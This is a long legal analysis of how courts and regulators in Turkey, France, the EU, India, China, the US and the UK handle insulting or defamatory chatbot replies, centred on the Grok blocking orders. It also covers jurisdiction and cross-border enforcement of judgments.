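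The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, relies on the UN Human Rights Committee in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Committee interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights and considers laws that penalise criticism of authority incompatible with that treaty. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about Article 299 in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) and urged Turkey to change the law.

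Germany once had a special offence of insulting foreign heads of state. In 2016 Turkey demanded the prosecution of Jan Böhmermann, a comedian who had read out an obscene poem about Erdoğan on German television. Prosecutors dropped the case, and parliament repealed the offence.

Hate speech laws are easier to defend, because the same UN treaty requires countries to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. Bans on denying historical crimes are more controversial, because the UN committee objects to laws that punish opinions about historical facts, while the European court has repeatedly accepted convictions for Holocaust denial. Supporters of these bans argue that denial is usually an attack on Jews presented as history. A company that resists an insult law therefore has stronger support in human rights law than one that resists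 France's ban on denial.

### Who intended the insult?

Turkish and German criminal courts can convict only human beings, although a company may face fines or confiscation under other rules. A prosecutor therefore has to find a person who meant to commit the crime.

The user is the most obvious person to hold responsible. Suppose someone in Ankara tags Grok on X and asks for the filthiest poem it can write about the president. The user chose the target and the tone and knew the reply would be public, so a court could reasonably treat Grok as the user's tool. But if the user asked only what the president did that day and got an obscene answer, the user intended no insult. Many real prompts fall between these two cases, such as when a user asks Grok for its honest opinion of Erdoğan and then tells it to be less polite.

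A manager or engineer is harder to prosecute. Turkish and German law recognise a weaker form of intent, in which a person foresees that a crime may result and accepts it. An executive who removed a filter after staff warned that the chatbot would start insulting politicians might meet that test. Knowing only that chatbots sometimes produce bad output probably would not be enough, because everyone in the industry knows that. Emails sent before the filter was removed would be the best evidence, but they are likely to be in another country.

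A prosecutor has an easier case once somebody at the company has seen the reply. Leaving a post online after reading it is a human decision, even if a machine wrote the post. This argument fails if the company deletes the reply within minutes of learning about it, and it rarely applies to private chats, which nobody reports.

French law sets the order in which people are prosecuted for press offences committed online. The director of the publication comes first, if the message was fixed before the public received it. Otherwise prosecutors pursue the author or, failing that, the "producer", who set up the service. Grok composes its replies on demand and they have no human author, so a French prosecutor might try to treat the person who runs the service as the producer. No French court appears to have decided whether to accept this approach.

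### Turkey's orders against Grok

In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each conversation. According to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*, the new instructions reportedly let Grok make politically incorrect claims it could support, and told it to treat mainstream media as potentially biased. Turkish users then asked Grok about political and religious figures, and some of its public replies were obscene. They included vulgar remarks about Erdoğan and his late mother, according to Associated Press' *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok*, which cited a pro-government news channel. Prosecutors also objected to remarks about Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad.

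The Ankara chief public prosecutor's office opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint and asked a court to ban access. Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace ruled on 9 July, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok*. In this kind of court, a single judge approves measures such as searches and blocking orders but does not decide guilt. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, said the authorities had identified about 50 of Grok's posts.

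Reuters reported that the court had blocked some of Grok's content, while the Associated Press reported a ban on the chatbot. Bianet's later article, *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, describes two decisions: a ban on Grok that nobody carried out, and a separate ruling on 9 July that blocked 50 posts. Consistent with this account, the transport minister said at the time that Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban but would if necessary. Grok remained available in Turkey, so Reuters described the practical effect correctly, and the Associated Press was right that a court had approved a ban.

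The judge who blocked the 50 posts cited national security and public order, which are grounds for blocking under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651, Turkey's internet law. It is hard to see how obscene remarks about a politician threaten national security, but these grounds were convenient for the prosecutor because they do not require proof that anybody intended an insult.

X deleted some of the posts and hid others only from users in Turkey, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*. In September 2025 a second order under Article 8/A targeted Grok's whole X account. X had still not hidden the account by August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. Akdeniz pointed out that X had a history of complying quickly with Turkish censorship requests, Al-Monitor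 (2025) reports. X has evidently been less willing to hide its own chatbot's account than that of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the jailed opposition politician, which it blocked in Turkey in May 2025.

The criminal investigation does not appear to have led to charges. Gönenç Gürkaynak, who works on AI regulation and is one of X's lawyers in Turkey, said he had never imagined that Grok might face "direct criminal prosecution".

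Turkish courts have also used the same grounds against posts that were not obscene. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an exile group critical of the Turkish government, cites an analysis that counted 12 more blocked Grok posts in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. The posts concerned allegations that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without taking the required exam, that another deputy minister was involved in stock market manipulation, that a university linked to a politician's wife issued fake diplomas, and that there were irregularities in an academic appointment. If the February 2025 date is correct, the July order was not Turkey's first against Grok, although many reports called it that.

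These 12 posts support the critics of Turkish law better than the obscene ones do. Some of the allegations may be false, and the officials could sue for defamation. But a court can block the posts on national security grounds without deciding whether the allegations are true.

### How blocking works

When someone opens a post on X, their browser encrypts the request, so the internet provider can see that it is going to X but not which post the person wants. Turkish officials argued in a Council of Europe document that no country can partially block a website that uses the encrypted "https" protocol. Turkey can therefore hide a single post only with X's help. If X refuses, internet providers would have to block all of X to hide the post, including the accounts of Turkish ministers.

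| Measure | Who carries it out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one post | The platform | New replies with the same content |
| Hide the chatbot's account | The platform | Private chats with the same chatbot |
| Block a domain | Internet providers | Users who connect through another country, and copies on other sites |
| Remove the app from a national app store | Apple or Google | Installed copies and the website |
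| Geoblock the whole chatbot | The provider | Users who appear to be abroad |

The first two measures can also be forms of geoblocking. X, for example, hid Grok's posts in Turkey but left them visible elsewhere, whereas deleting a post removes it for everyone. Blocking Grok's account would have stopped its public replies to Turkish users, but they could still have used the separate Grok chat window inside X, as Bianet pointed out.

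A government that wants to stop private chats has to act against the service itself. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexualised images, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both restored access within weeks after X promised safeguards. A temporary block can give a government leverage over the company, which is able to change the model, but it is a clumsy way to deal with particular words because it cuts off the whole service.

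Users can get around a domain block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Foreign eSIMs (downloadable mobile subscriptions) can do the same. Turkey began blocking eSIM sellers on 10 July 2025, the day after the Grok ruling, though nothing suggests that Grok was the reason. Geoblocking has the same weakness, because companies usually guess a user's location from their internet address.

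Article 8/A also lets Turkey's telecommunications regulator, the BTK, block content quickly, because it doesn't need a court order first, as Global Voices' *Digital censorship and political repression* (2025) explains. The BTK must seek a judge's approval afterwards. This helps against a post that is spreading quickly, but the company gets no chance to object before the post is blocked.

### Why removing a post does not stop the next one

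A Turkish court can block an existing post by listing its address, and anyone in Turkey can check whether the post is still visible. But the block does not change the model, which can write the same sentence for the next user.

Suppose a prompt produces an obscene insult once in 200 attempts. If 10,000 more people send that prompt, they will get about 50 new insults, as many as the Ankara court blocked. The court would have to find each new reply and issue another order. If the replies appeared in private chats, the court would have no addresses to list.

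An order against future output would deal with this problem, but a court would struggle to write a good one. If it banned a particular sentence, the company could easily filter that sentence, but the model could still make the same insult in other words. If it banned insults to the president in general, the company would need software to decide what counts as an insult. The Munich court avoided this difficulty by banning Google from repeating specific false claims about two publishers, since anyone can compare a new reply with a list of factual claims. A court can't write a similar list to cover every expression of contempt.

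Even a fairly accurate filter would suppress a lot of lawful speech. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies about Erdoğan in a month, and 1,000 of them are criminal insults. A filter that catches 95% of the insults and wrongly blocks 2% of the other replies would let 50 insults through and block almost 20,000 lawful replies. A company facing prosecution for the 50 would probably make the filter stricter.

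The Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that attempts to stop AI systems from responding on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. The Turkish orders known so far concern posts and an account and do not specify how Grok must answer in future, but they may still have influenced its answers. In July 2025, Grok's account posted that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Grok had also praised Hitler that week, causing outrage in many countries, so the Turkish orders were probably not the main reason for this action.

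### Turkey's proposed AI laws

Turkey was still debating AI legislation in late 2026. Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content* summarises the most relevant bill, which reached parliament on 7 November 2025. Under the bill, a user who directs an AI system to commit the offence of insult would be the principal offender. If the system's design or training made the offence easier, the developer's liability would increase. AI-generated content that violates personal rights or threatens public security would have to be blocked within six hours, with content providers and developers jointly responsible. The BTK could also issue emergency orders on grounds of public order or election security, with penalties of up to 10 million lira for disobeying them.

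The rule for users makes sense when someone deliberately asks for an insult, but it does not cover an innocent question that produces one. The rule for developers could cover xAI's July 2025 change to the system prompt. But almost any design that lets a chatbot write freely makes insults easier to produce, so developers would need a clearer idea of which precautions are enough.

Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* lists this bill as under deliberation. Members of parliament have introduced others. CMS's *Türkiye’s parliament receives first criminal regulation on AI-generated content* describes a December 2025 bill that would require labels on AI-generated content. CMS's *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law introducing platform liability* describes a January 2026 bill that would make platforms liable for AI-generated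 communications circulated without a person's consent.

In September 2026, a parliamentary commission went further and proposed a national AI authority (Haberler, *TBMM Yapay Zeka Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez*, 2026). By 18 November, the government was still only considering labels for AI-generated content and a deepfake offence for its next package of judicial reforms (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content*). None of these proposals appears to have become law. Turkish authorities have been able to act without them because Law No. 5651 already lets them block a post, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

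### France's investigation of a post about Auschwitz

On 17 November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass executions. The Nazis used the chambers for mass murder, and the disinfection claim is a common form of Holocaust denial. Two days later the post was still online and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Grok later wrote that the post was wrong and had been deleted.

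The Paris prosecutor added the post to an existing investigation of X. The European Jewish Congress' *French authorities probing Grok AI over "Holocaust-denying comments"* quotes the office's announcement that investigators would also analyse how the AI functions. The investigation began in January 2025 over suspicions about X's algorithms and data extraction, and later expanded to include sexual deepfakes and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images.

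French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the people who had run the platform at the time, but neither came. On 7 May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, Yaccarino, xAI, X Corp and X.AI Holdings Corp under formal investigation. The judges could issue a warrant with the same effect for anyone who failed to appear, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had called the original investigation politically motivated.

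*Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported in August that, in a forthcoming book, the head of the Paris cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. Formal investigation comes before any trial and is not a finding of guilt. No decision on the prosecutor's request appears to have followed.

The Holocaust denial charge looks difficult to prove against Musk personally. Investigators would need evidence that he wanted such posts, accepted that Grok would write them or knowingly left this one online. The two days the post stayed online are the most promising part of the case, because somebody at X probably noticed a post with a million views, though not necessarily Musk. The other suspected offences do not depend on this post, so the case could continue even if judges dropped the denial charge.

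### The European Commission's case against X

The European Commission enforces the DSA against the largest platforms and does not need to prove that anyone intended a crime. The act requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In January 2026, it opened proceedings over Grok's use on X, mainly because of sexualised images.

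Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok as a potential risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, though X might argue that it is a separate product. Vergnolle's argument is convincing for Grok's public replies, which appear in the same threads as users' posts, but it would be weaker for conversations in Grok's own app.

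The Commission had still not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026. She worries that if it cannot act effectively over images of child abuse, which are plainly illegal, it will struggle even more with contested content. Insults and hate speech are examples, because German and French prosecutors may disagree about whether a particular reply is illegal. The Commission would not need to settle that disagreement, however, to fault X for failing to test Grok at all.

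This approach also suits chatbots better than a list of posts does, because it examines the model's general behaviour. A regulator can ask whether a company tested a new system prompt in French before using it, how often the model denied the Holocaust in those tests, and what the company did about it. But a victim of one terrible reply gets no compensation from such a case, and this one has already taken most of a year.

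### India's two routes to a takedown

Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government block public access to information for reasons such as national security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. It covers information "generated" in a computer as well as information someone stores or sends, so it applies to a chatbot's reply regardless of who counts as the author. An insult alone is not grounds for blocking, though officials could argue that an insult to a religion threatens public order. If an intermediary disobeys a blocking order, its staff can face up to seven years in prison.

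India's Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), partly because the procedure has safeguards. A committee examines most requests, officials must record their reasons, and the company normally gets a hearing. However, the orders are usually confidential, so the public can't easily find out what the government has blocked.

Since 2024, officials have also used a portal called Sahyog, which lets many central and state agencies send takedown notices directly to platforms. They rely on Section 79, the safe harbour that a platform can lose by ignoring an official notice. X refused to join and sued. It argued that Section 79 only sets out when a platform loses protection and gives officials no power to block content, so the government was avoiding the safeguards of Section 69A.

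The Karnataka High Court rejected X's case on 24 September 2025. It upheld Sahyog and held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to Indian citizens. X announced within days that it would appeal. Under new government rules, only fairly senior officials may send notices since November 2025, and they must give reasons. But since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to comply, down from 36.

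X's argument about Section 79 is strong, because the safeguards in Section 69A mean little if officials can get the same result through Section 79 without them. Both sections require officials to identify existing information, and neither is designed for a model's future answers. An Indian court would therefore face the same difficulty as the Turkish one if it wanted Grok to stop composing a certain kind of reply.

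### China makes providers responsible before release

China avoids many of these problems by regulating the provider before anyone sees a reply. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and remain the basic rules for chatbots offered to the public. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so regulators do not have to decide whether the model, the user or the company was the author. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, report that generated content must align with "socialist core values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image.

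These categories are much broader than the Turkish offence of insulting the president. Even polite, accurate criticism of the Communist Party could break the rules. The provider of a chatbot that can influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that the internet regulator requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the party. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. It should refuse no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable questions, presumably because a chatbot that refused everything would be useless.

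According to Ball and Hackemann, companies start filtering even earlier, by removing problematic material from the training data so that the model never learns some of what the government wants to suppress. The companies then train the model to refuse or give approved answers. A user cannot tell from the reply at which stage the censorship happened.

Article 14 of the Chinese rules also requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. The Turkish orders against Grok included no such duty. It makes more technical sense than blocking 50 posts, because it addresses the source of later replies. Chinese law lets the government choose whether to use this duty to stop a chatbot from denying the Holocaust or from mentioning a massacre that really happened. If a foreign chatbot breaks the rules,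 Article 20 lets the authorities take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

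## Whose courts and whose law decide, and how far does an order reach?

The courts where the victim lives can often hear the case, and they usually apply their own law. Making a foreign company obey is harder, unless it has money or a business there that it could lose. Lawyers treat these as separate questions: which court may hear a case (jurisdiction), which law the court applies (applicable law), and where its order takes effect. The answers can involve different places. For example, a Delaware court might have had to apply Tennessee law in Robby Starbuck's case against Google.

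### Which court may hear the case?

People can use ChatGPT or Grok in most countries, so a chatbot company could face a libel suit almost anywhere if availability alone gave courts jurisdiction. Courts limit their jurisdiction in different ways.

In the Campact case, LG Hamburg asked whom Grok's post was meant for. Grok had replied in German, under a German post, for German users, about a German association. Hogan Lovells notes that the court did not rely on Grok's general availability in Germany. The judges cited a Federal Court of Justice precedent, apparently its 2010 ruling on a *New York Times* article about a businessman living in Germany. That ruling requires a clear connection between the text and Germany.

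Lawyers call this a targeting test. It works well for newspapers, which choose their readers, but a chatbot answers in whatever language the user writes. If a student in Chile asks Grok in German about Campact, the reply will be in German, but it is hard to say that xAI aimed it at Germany.

The Hamburg court used German rules because xAI is an American company. If the defendant is based in an EU country, as Google's Irish subsidiary is, the EU's Brussels Ia regulation applies instead. In the leading case, *eDate Advertising* (2011), a man convicted of murder in Germany sued an Austrian website, and a French actor sued a British newspaper. The Court of Justice held that a victim can sue for all the damage either in the publisher's home country or in the country where the victim has their "centre of interests", which is usually where they live. The victim can also sue in any other EU country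 where people could read the text, but only for the damage done there.

The same court applied this to companies in *Bolagsupplysningen* (2017), after a Swedish trade federation put an Estonian company on a blacklist. IPPT's *CJEU on jurisdiction regarding online publications* (2017) explains that a company's centre of interests is where it does most of its business, even if it is registered elsewhere. Under the same ruling, according to Conflict of Laws' *CJEU on the place of the damage*, a court cannot order the removal of a text merely because people in its country could read it, because removal affects readers everywhere. That reasoning suits a web page better than a chatbot, which composes each reply separately and could leave out a claim for users in one country only.

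The Munich publishers had their head office in Munich, so LG München I could easily hear their case against Google.

Australia has a broader rule. In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), a Melbourne businessman sued Dow Jones, an American publisher, over an article it had put on a server in New Jersey. The High Court held that the libel happened where subscribers downloaded and read the article, so a court in Victoria could hear the case and apply Victorian law. Dow Jones objected that publishers would have to consider the law of every country. The judges thought this fear was unrealistic, because a publisher who names someone can nearly always work out which country's libel law that person will use. This reasoning does not help a chatbot company, which does not know in advance whom its model will name.

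American courts first decide whether they have power over the defendant. Anyone can sue a company in the state where it is headquartered or incorporated, which for OpenAI and Google means California or Delaware. A court in another state needs a connection between that state and the statement. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let a California actress sue two Florida journalists in California, because they had written about her life there and knew the harm would occur there. In 2002, however, a federal appeals court refused to let a Virginia prison warden sue two Connecticut newspapers in Virginia, because the papers had written for readers in Connecticut, even though people in Virginia could read their websites.

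Neither ruling settles what happens when someone in Virginia asks a chatbot about a Virginian. The company can argue that the user chose the subject, and the claimant can reply that the company chose to do business in Virginia and sent the answer there. The claimant seems to have the better argument, because the company delivered that text to a particular person in the state, which a newspaper's website does not deliberately do.

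### Which country's law applies?

For most civil wrongs, EU courts use the Rome II regulation, which normally applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. Rome II excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation, so each country still uses its own rule to decide which law applies to them. The legislators could not agree on a common rule. Publishers feared having to satisfy the strictest libel law in Europe, and the European Parliament wanted a rule more favourable to publishers.

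LG München I therefore applied Article 40 of the EGBGB, the German statute on choosing between national laws. Under Article 40, the law of the country where the defendant acted normally applies, but the victim can demand the law of the country where the harm occurred. The victim must do this early in the case, and the publishers did so in their application. The judges found that harm had occurred in Germany because the overviews were mainly for German speakers.

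If the publishers had not asked for German law, the court would have had to decide where Google acts when its software writes a summary. That might be Ireland, where the subsidiary has its seat, or California, where engineers designed the system, or the country where the server was. The server's location would be a poor choice, since the company can move the work between data centres without anyone noticing.

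EU law may also restrict the use of German law against an Irish company. *Victims of infringements of personality rights by means of the internet* (2011), the EU Court of Justice's press release on *eDate*, states that a country cannot impose stricter requirements on a website operator than the law of the operator's home country in the EU does. The Munich court did not discuss this rule. The rule might not have protected Google, because Irish libel law also makes the publisher prove that an accusation is true. Although it has exceptions, the rule could matter more for insults, because a company based in Ireland could argue that Irish law has no ban comparable to Germany's.

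Criminal courts, by contrast, apply their own country's criminal law and ask only whether enough of the crime happened there. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that German law covered Holocaust denial on an Australian website because people in Germany could read it. Later German rulings have been narrower. A Turkish prosecutor investigating a chatbot's reply likewise need not consider whether California law allows it.

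### Can a court control what people read in other countries?

A French case against Yahoo raised this question in 2000. LICRA, an anti-racism group, and a Jewish students' union objected to auctions of Nazi objects on Yahoo's American site. A Paris judge ordered Yahoo to block French users from the auctions. Yahoo said it could not tell who was French. Experts estimated that it could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked people where they were. The judge threatened a penalty of 100,000 francs a day if Yahoo did not comply.

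The Paris judge tried to control only what people in France could see, although the order affected a website in the United States. Yahoo asked an American court to declare the order unenforceable and won at first. In 2006 an appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protected Yahoo.

Canada's Supreme Court went further in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). A company had been selling a rival's network equipment as its own and had ignored several court orders. Google removed hundreds of the company's pages, but only from google.ca, and most of the customers were outside Canada. The court ordered Google to remove the company's websites from its search results worldwide. The judges doubted that any country would object to stopping sales of this kind, and said that Google could ask them to change the order if it required Google to break foreign law. *Equustek* is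 a weak precedent for an order to stop calling a president corrupt, because such an order would cause far more disagreement.

The Court of Justice considered worldwide orders twice in the autumn of 2019. *Google v. CNIL* concerned people's right to have certain search results about them removed. The French data protection authority, CNIL, wanted Google to remove these results from every version of its search engine. The court held that EU law requires removal only within the EU, along with measures to discourage users there from finding the results through a foreign version. But it left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against the freedom to receive information.

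The court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* nine days later. A Facebook user had called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf" and a traitor. The court held that the EU's rules for hosts did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove the post, identical posts and posts with essentially the same meaning. The order could apply worldwide if international law allowed it. But Facebook only had to find posts that software could recognise without the company having to judge them itself. Language models can now recognise most paraphrases, so a court could expect much more from a company today than in 2019.

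LG München I refused to limit its injunction against Google to Germany, but its reasoning covers only the EU. The judges relied on Brussels Ia, which requires other EU countries to recognise a German judgment. They gave no reason why Google should have to change what it tells users in Brazil, for example. Google could reasonably read the injunction as applying only in the EU, although the wording contains no such limit.

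### Enforcing a judgment abroad

A claimant who wins in one country may need a court in another to collect the money. The SPEECH Act makes this difficult in the United States. Congress passed it in 2010 after a Saudi businessman won a libel case in England against Rachel Ehrenfeld, an American author whose book had sold 23 copies there.

Under the act, an American court must reject a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does, or the claimant would have won under American law anyway. The claimant must also show that the foreign court had jurisdiction by American standards. The act also protects online services that Section 230 would have covered, though this protection probably doesn't extend to words that a chatbot composed. The act defines defamation to include claims that speech caused "criticism, dishonor, or condemnation", so it seems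 to cover many judgments about insults too.

The Munich publishers would probably fail this test, because the court did not require them to prove fault and made Google prove that some of its accusations were true. But they do not need an American court, because Google has a large business in Europe. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) similarly points out that a proposed Wyoming law based partly on the SPEECH Act would not have stopped a foreign regulator from fining American platforms that operate abroad.

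Judgments are much easier to enforce across borders within the EU. The main test of the limits on enforcement is a dispute between Real Madrid and the French newspaper *Le Monde*, which had reported that the football club used the services of the head of a cycling doping ring. Spanish courts awarded €300,000 to the club and €30,000 to a member of its medical team. The Paris Court of Appeal refused to enforce the awards because they would discourage journalists from reporting on matters of public interest.

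In October 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that French courts must refuse enforcement if it would manifestly breach press freedom, but should refuse only the part of the damages that is clearly excessive (Marchadier, 2024, *CJEU Clarifies the Influence of Fundamental Rights*). They cannot reconsider how badly the newspaper behaved or how much harm it did. France's highest civil court overturned the Paris ruling in May 2025, partly because the appeal judges had reconsidered both, and sent the case back to Paris (Marchadier, 2025, *French Supreme Court Rules after Preliminary Ruling*). The case arose under an older regulation, but Colin, Frühling and Depaepe consider the Court of Justice's ruling fully relevant to Brussels Ia (2025, *Enforcement of Judgments 2025*).

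A chatbot company would gain little from the *Le Monde* ruling. The ruling is meant to protect the press, and French courts must consider what the defendant can afford. An award of €330,000 is significant for a newspaper but would hardly matter to Google. The ruling also concerns damages, whereas most of the German chatbot claimants wanted injunctions.

The United Kingdom has left the EU system. An international convention on enforcing judgments took effect there in July 2025, but it excludes defamation, so a claimant with a German libel judgment would have to rely on older English rules to enforce it in London.

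### When would obeying one country break another's law?

National speech laws can differ without forcing a company to break any of them. A conflict is weak if one country forbids what another merely permits. American law allows a chatbot to call a president a coward but does not require it to, so a company can comply with both American and Turkish law by blocking the insult. A conflict is strict if one country requires what another forbids, because the company then breaks one country's law even if the chatbot says nothing.

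Some conflicts look strict, but a chatbot can avoid them by refusing to answer. Turkish prosecutors have charged people who described the mass killing of Armenians from 1915 as genocide, and Cyprus made it a crime in 2015 to deny that it was one. A chatbot asked whether the killings were genocide therefore risks legal trouble in Turkey if it says yes and in Cyprus if it says no. Neither country requires it to give an opinion, so it can legally refuse, though this harms users who want to learn about the killings.

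After losing *Equustek*, Google persuaded a California judge that Section 230 protected it from having to obey the Canadian order, then asked a court in British Columbia to cancel that order. The Canadian judge refused in 2018 because, although the American ruling meant that Google did not have to remove the websites in the United States, nothing in American law prevented it from doing so.

Since 2025, American officials have argued that obeying foreign speech laws can itself be illegal. On 21 August 2025, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to 13 technology companies, including the chatbot providers Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands* (2025). He warned that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government can violate Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business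 practices. Ferguson argued that Americans do not expect such censorship, so a company that practises it may be deceiving them. It might also be unfair to apply a foreign country's rules to people outside that country.

The letter has little legal force by itself because it is neither a rule nor a court ruling. To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a company had misled users about something important to them, which would be difficult if the company had openly announced its policy. To prove unfairness, it would have to show a substantial injury that users could not reasonably avoid, but users can often switch to another chatbot. The company would also have a First Amendment defence if courts treat a chatbot's replies as the company's speech.

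The warning is also fairly narrow. Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025) explains that the FTC is worried about companies adopting one global policy for simplicity. A company that hides a reply only from users in Turkey has not applied Turkish law to Americans. The warning would matter most if a foreign court issued a worldwide order, because obeying it would change what Americans read. That would be a strict conflict if American courts accepted Ferguson's interpretation of Section 5.

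A Texas law from 2021 comes closer to requiring publication. It bars large social networks from removing users' posts because of the viewpoint they express. If X deleted a Texan's post worldwide to satisfy a Turkish court, it might break this law. But the law doesn't protect what the platform's own chatbot writes, and X could avoid the problem by hiding the post only in Turkey. The US Supreme Court also cast serious doubt on the law in 2024.

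Congress is considering the GRANITE Act, which Representative Michael Rulli introduced in August 2026. Reason's *Foreign regulators are trying to censor Americans online* (2026) reports that the bill would bar American courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines and orders based on censorship laws. It would also let Americans ask a court to declare such a judgment unenforceable. In effect, the bill would extend the idea behind the SPEECH Act from defamation to hate speech and online safety laws. It had apparently not passed by 18 November, when Inserra's *The GRANITE Act* (2026) described what it would do if it passed. A Wyoming version, which would also have let people sue foreign governments for damages, failed in March, according to LegiList's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026).

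The federal bill would not create a strict conflict, because a company could still choose to obey a foreign order. Alexandersson (2026) points out in *GRANITE ACT* that the bill would probably not protect the European subsidiaries of large American companies. It would mainly help companies with nothing to lose abroad. When the British regulator Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £520,000 in 2026, 4chan's lawyer responded with a picture of a giant hamster. Google could not safely respond that way because it has more to lose abroad.

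Therefore, none of these American measures clearly puts a chatbot company in strict conflict today, provided the company can treat users differently by country.

### One sentence about a president in four countries

Suppose users in the United States, Germany, Turkey and the United Kingdom ask a chatbot what President Kaya, a fictional president of Turkey, is like. The chatbot answers that Kaya is "a coward who took bribes". Kaya never took a bribe, the users did not ask for an insult, and nobody at the company knew about the reply. The company is American but serves EU users through an Irish subsidiary.

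"Took bribes" is a factual claim, because a court can hear evidence about whether it is true. "Coward" is an opinion. LG München I used the same test for the statements about the publishers, and noted that German law treats a statement as an opinion if it inseparably mixes fact and judgement. A judge could easily separate "took bribes" from "coward", since the accusation of bribery remains if "coward" is removed.

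In the United States, the First Amendment protects the use of the word "coward". Kaya could sue over the bribery claim in the company's home state but would have to prove actual malice. When Ariel Sharon, then an Israeli minister, sued *Time* magazine in New York, the jury found in 1985 that the magazine had made a false and defamatory statement about him, but he lost because he had not proved actual malice. He also sued in Israel, where he did not have to prove it, and *Time* settled.

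A German court would be more sympathetic to Kaya about the bribery claim, but it might not be able to order the company to stop making it. Kaya's centre of interests is in Turkey, so under Brussels Ia Kaya could sue the Irish subsidiary in Ireland for all the damage, or in Germany for the damage done there. *Bolagsupplysningen* would probably rule out a German injunction against the subsidiary. Brussels Ia does not protect the American parent in this way, so a German court could apply the targeting test. Kaya might therefore have a better chance of an injunction against the parent, if it was also responsible for the reply.

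German courts can also ban insults to foreign leaders. In 2017 a Hamburg court banned most of Jan Böhmermann's poem about Erdoğan. That poem was far more abusive than "coward", a word that a politician would normally have to tolerate. But the company's position is weaker than a comedian's, because the Munich judges gave little weight to an opinion that came from an algorithm.

Turkish law separates the two parts less sharply. Article 125 of the Penal Code, the ordinary offence of insult, covers both abuse and accusations of specific dishonourable acts. If the victim is absent, the offence requires that at least three people learn of the insult. It is unclear whether separate private chats with three strangers would count. Even without a conviction, a judge could block the reply or the service.

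An English court would probably decline to hear the case against the American company. Under the Defamation Act 2013, it can hear a claim against a defendant based outside the UK only if England is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. Kaya lives in Turkey and has most of their reputation there. If the court did hear the case, the company might defend "coward" as an honest opinion. But a claimant can normally defeat that defence by showing that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and nobody at the company had any opinion of Kaya.

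| Country and words | Likely defendant | Fault needed | Shield | Remedy | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, "took bribes" | American company | Actual malice | First Amendment; Section 230 probably does not apply (unsettled) | Damages | Good, because the company is there |
| United States, "coward" | None | No degree of fault is enough | First Amendment | None | Does not arise |
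| Germany, "took bribes" | Irish subsidiary or American parent | None for an injunction; intent or negligence for damages | DSA Article 6 probably does not apply (unsettled) | Damages; injunction unsettled because Kaya lives in Turkey | Good in the EU, poor in the United States |
| Germany, "coward" | Same companies | None for an injunction | Freedom of expression, but its weight for generated opinions is unsettled | Probably none | Same as for the bribery claim |
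| Turkey, both parts | A manager or user for a crime; the company for a block | Intent for a crime; none for a block | Lack of intent; whether private chats count is unsettled | Prison or a fine; blocking order | A block works inside Turkey; a conviction has little effect in the United States |
| United Kingdom, "took bribes" | American company | None | The court will probably decline to hear the case | Damages or an injunction if it does | Poor in the United States because of the SPEECH Act |
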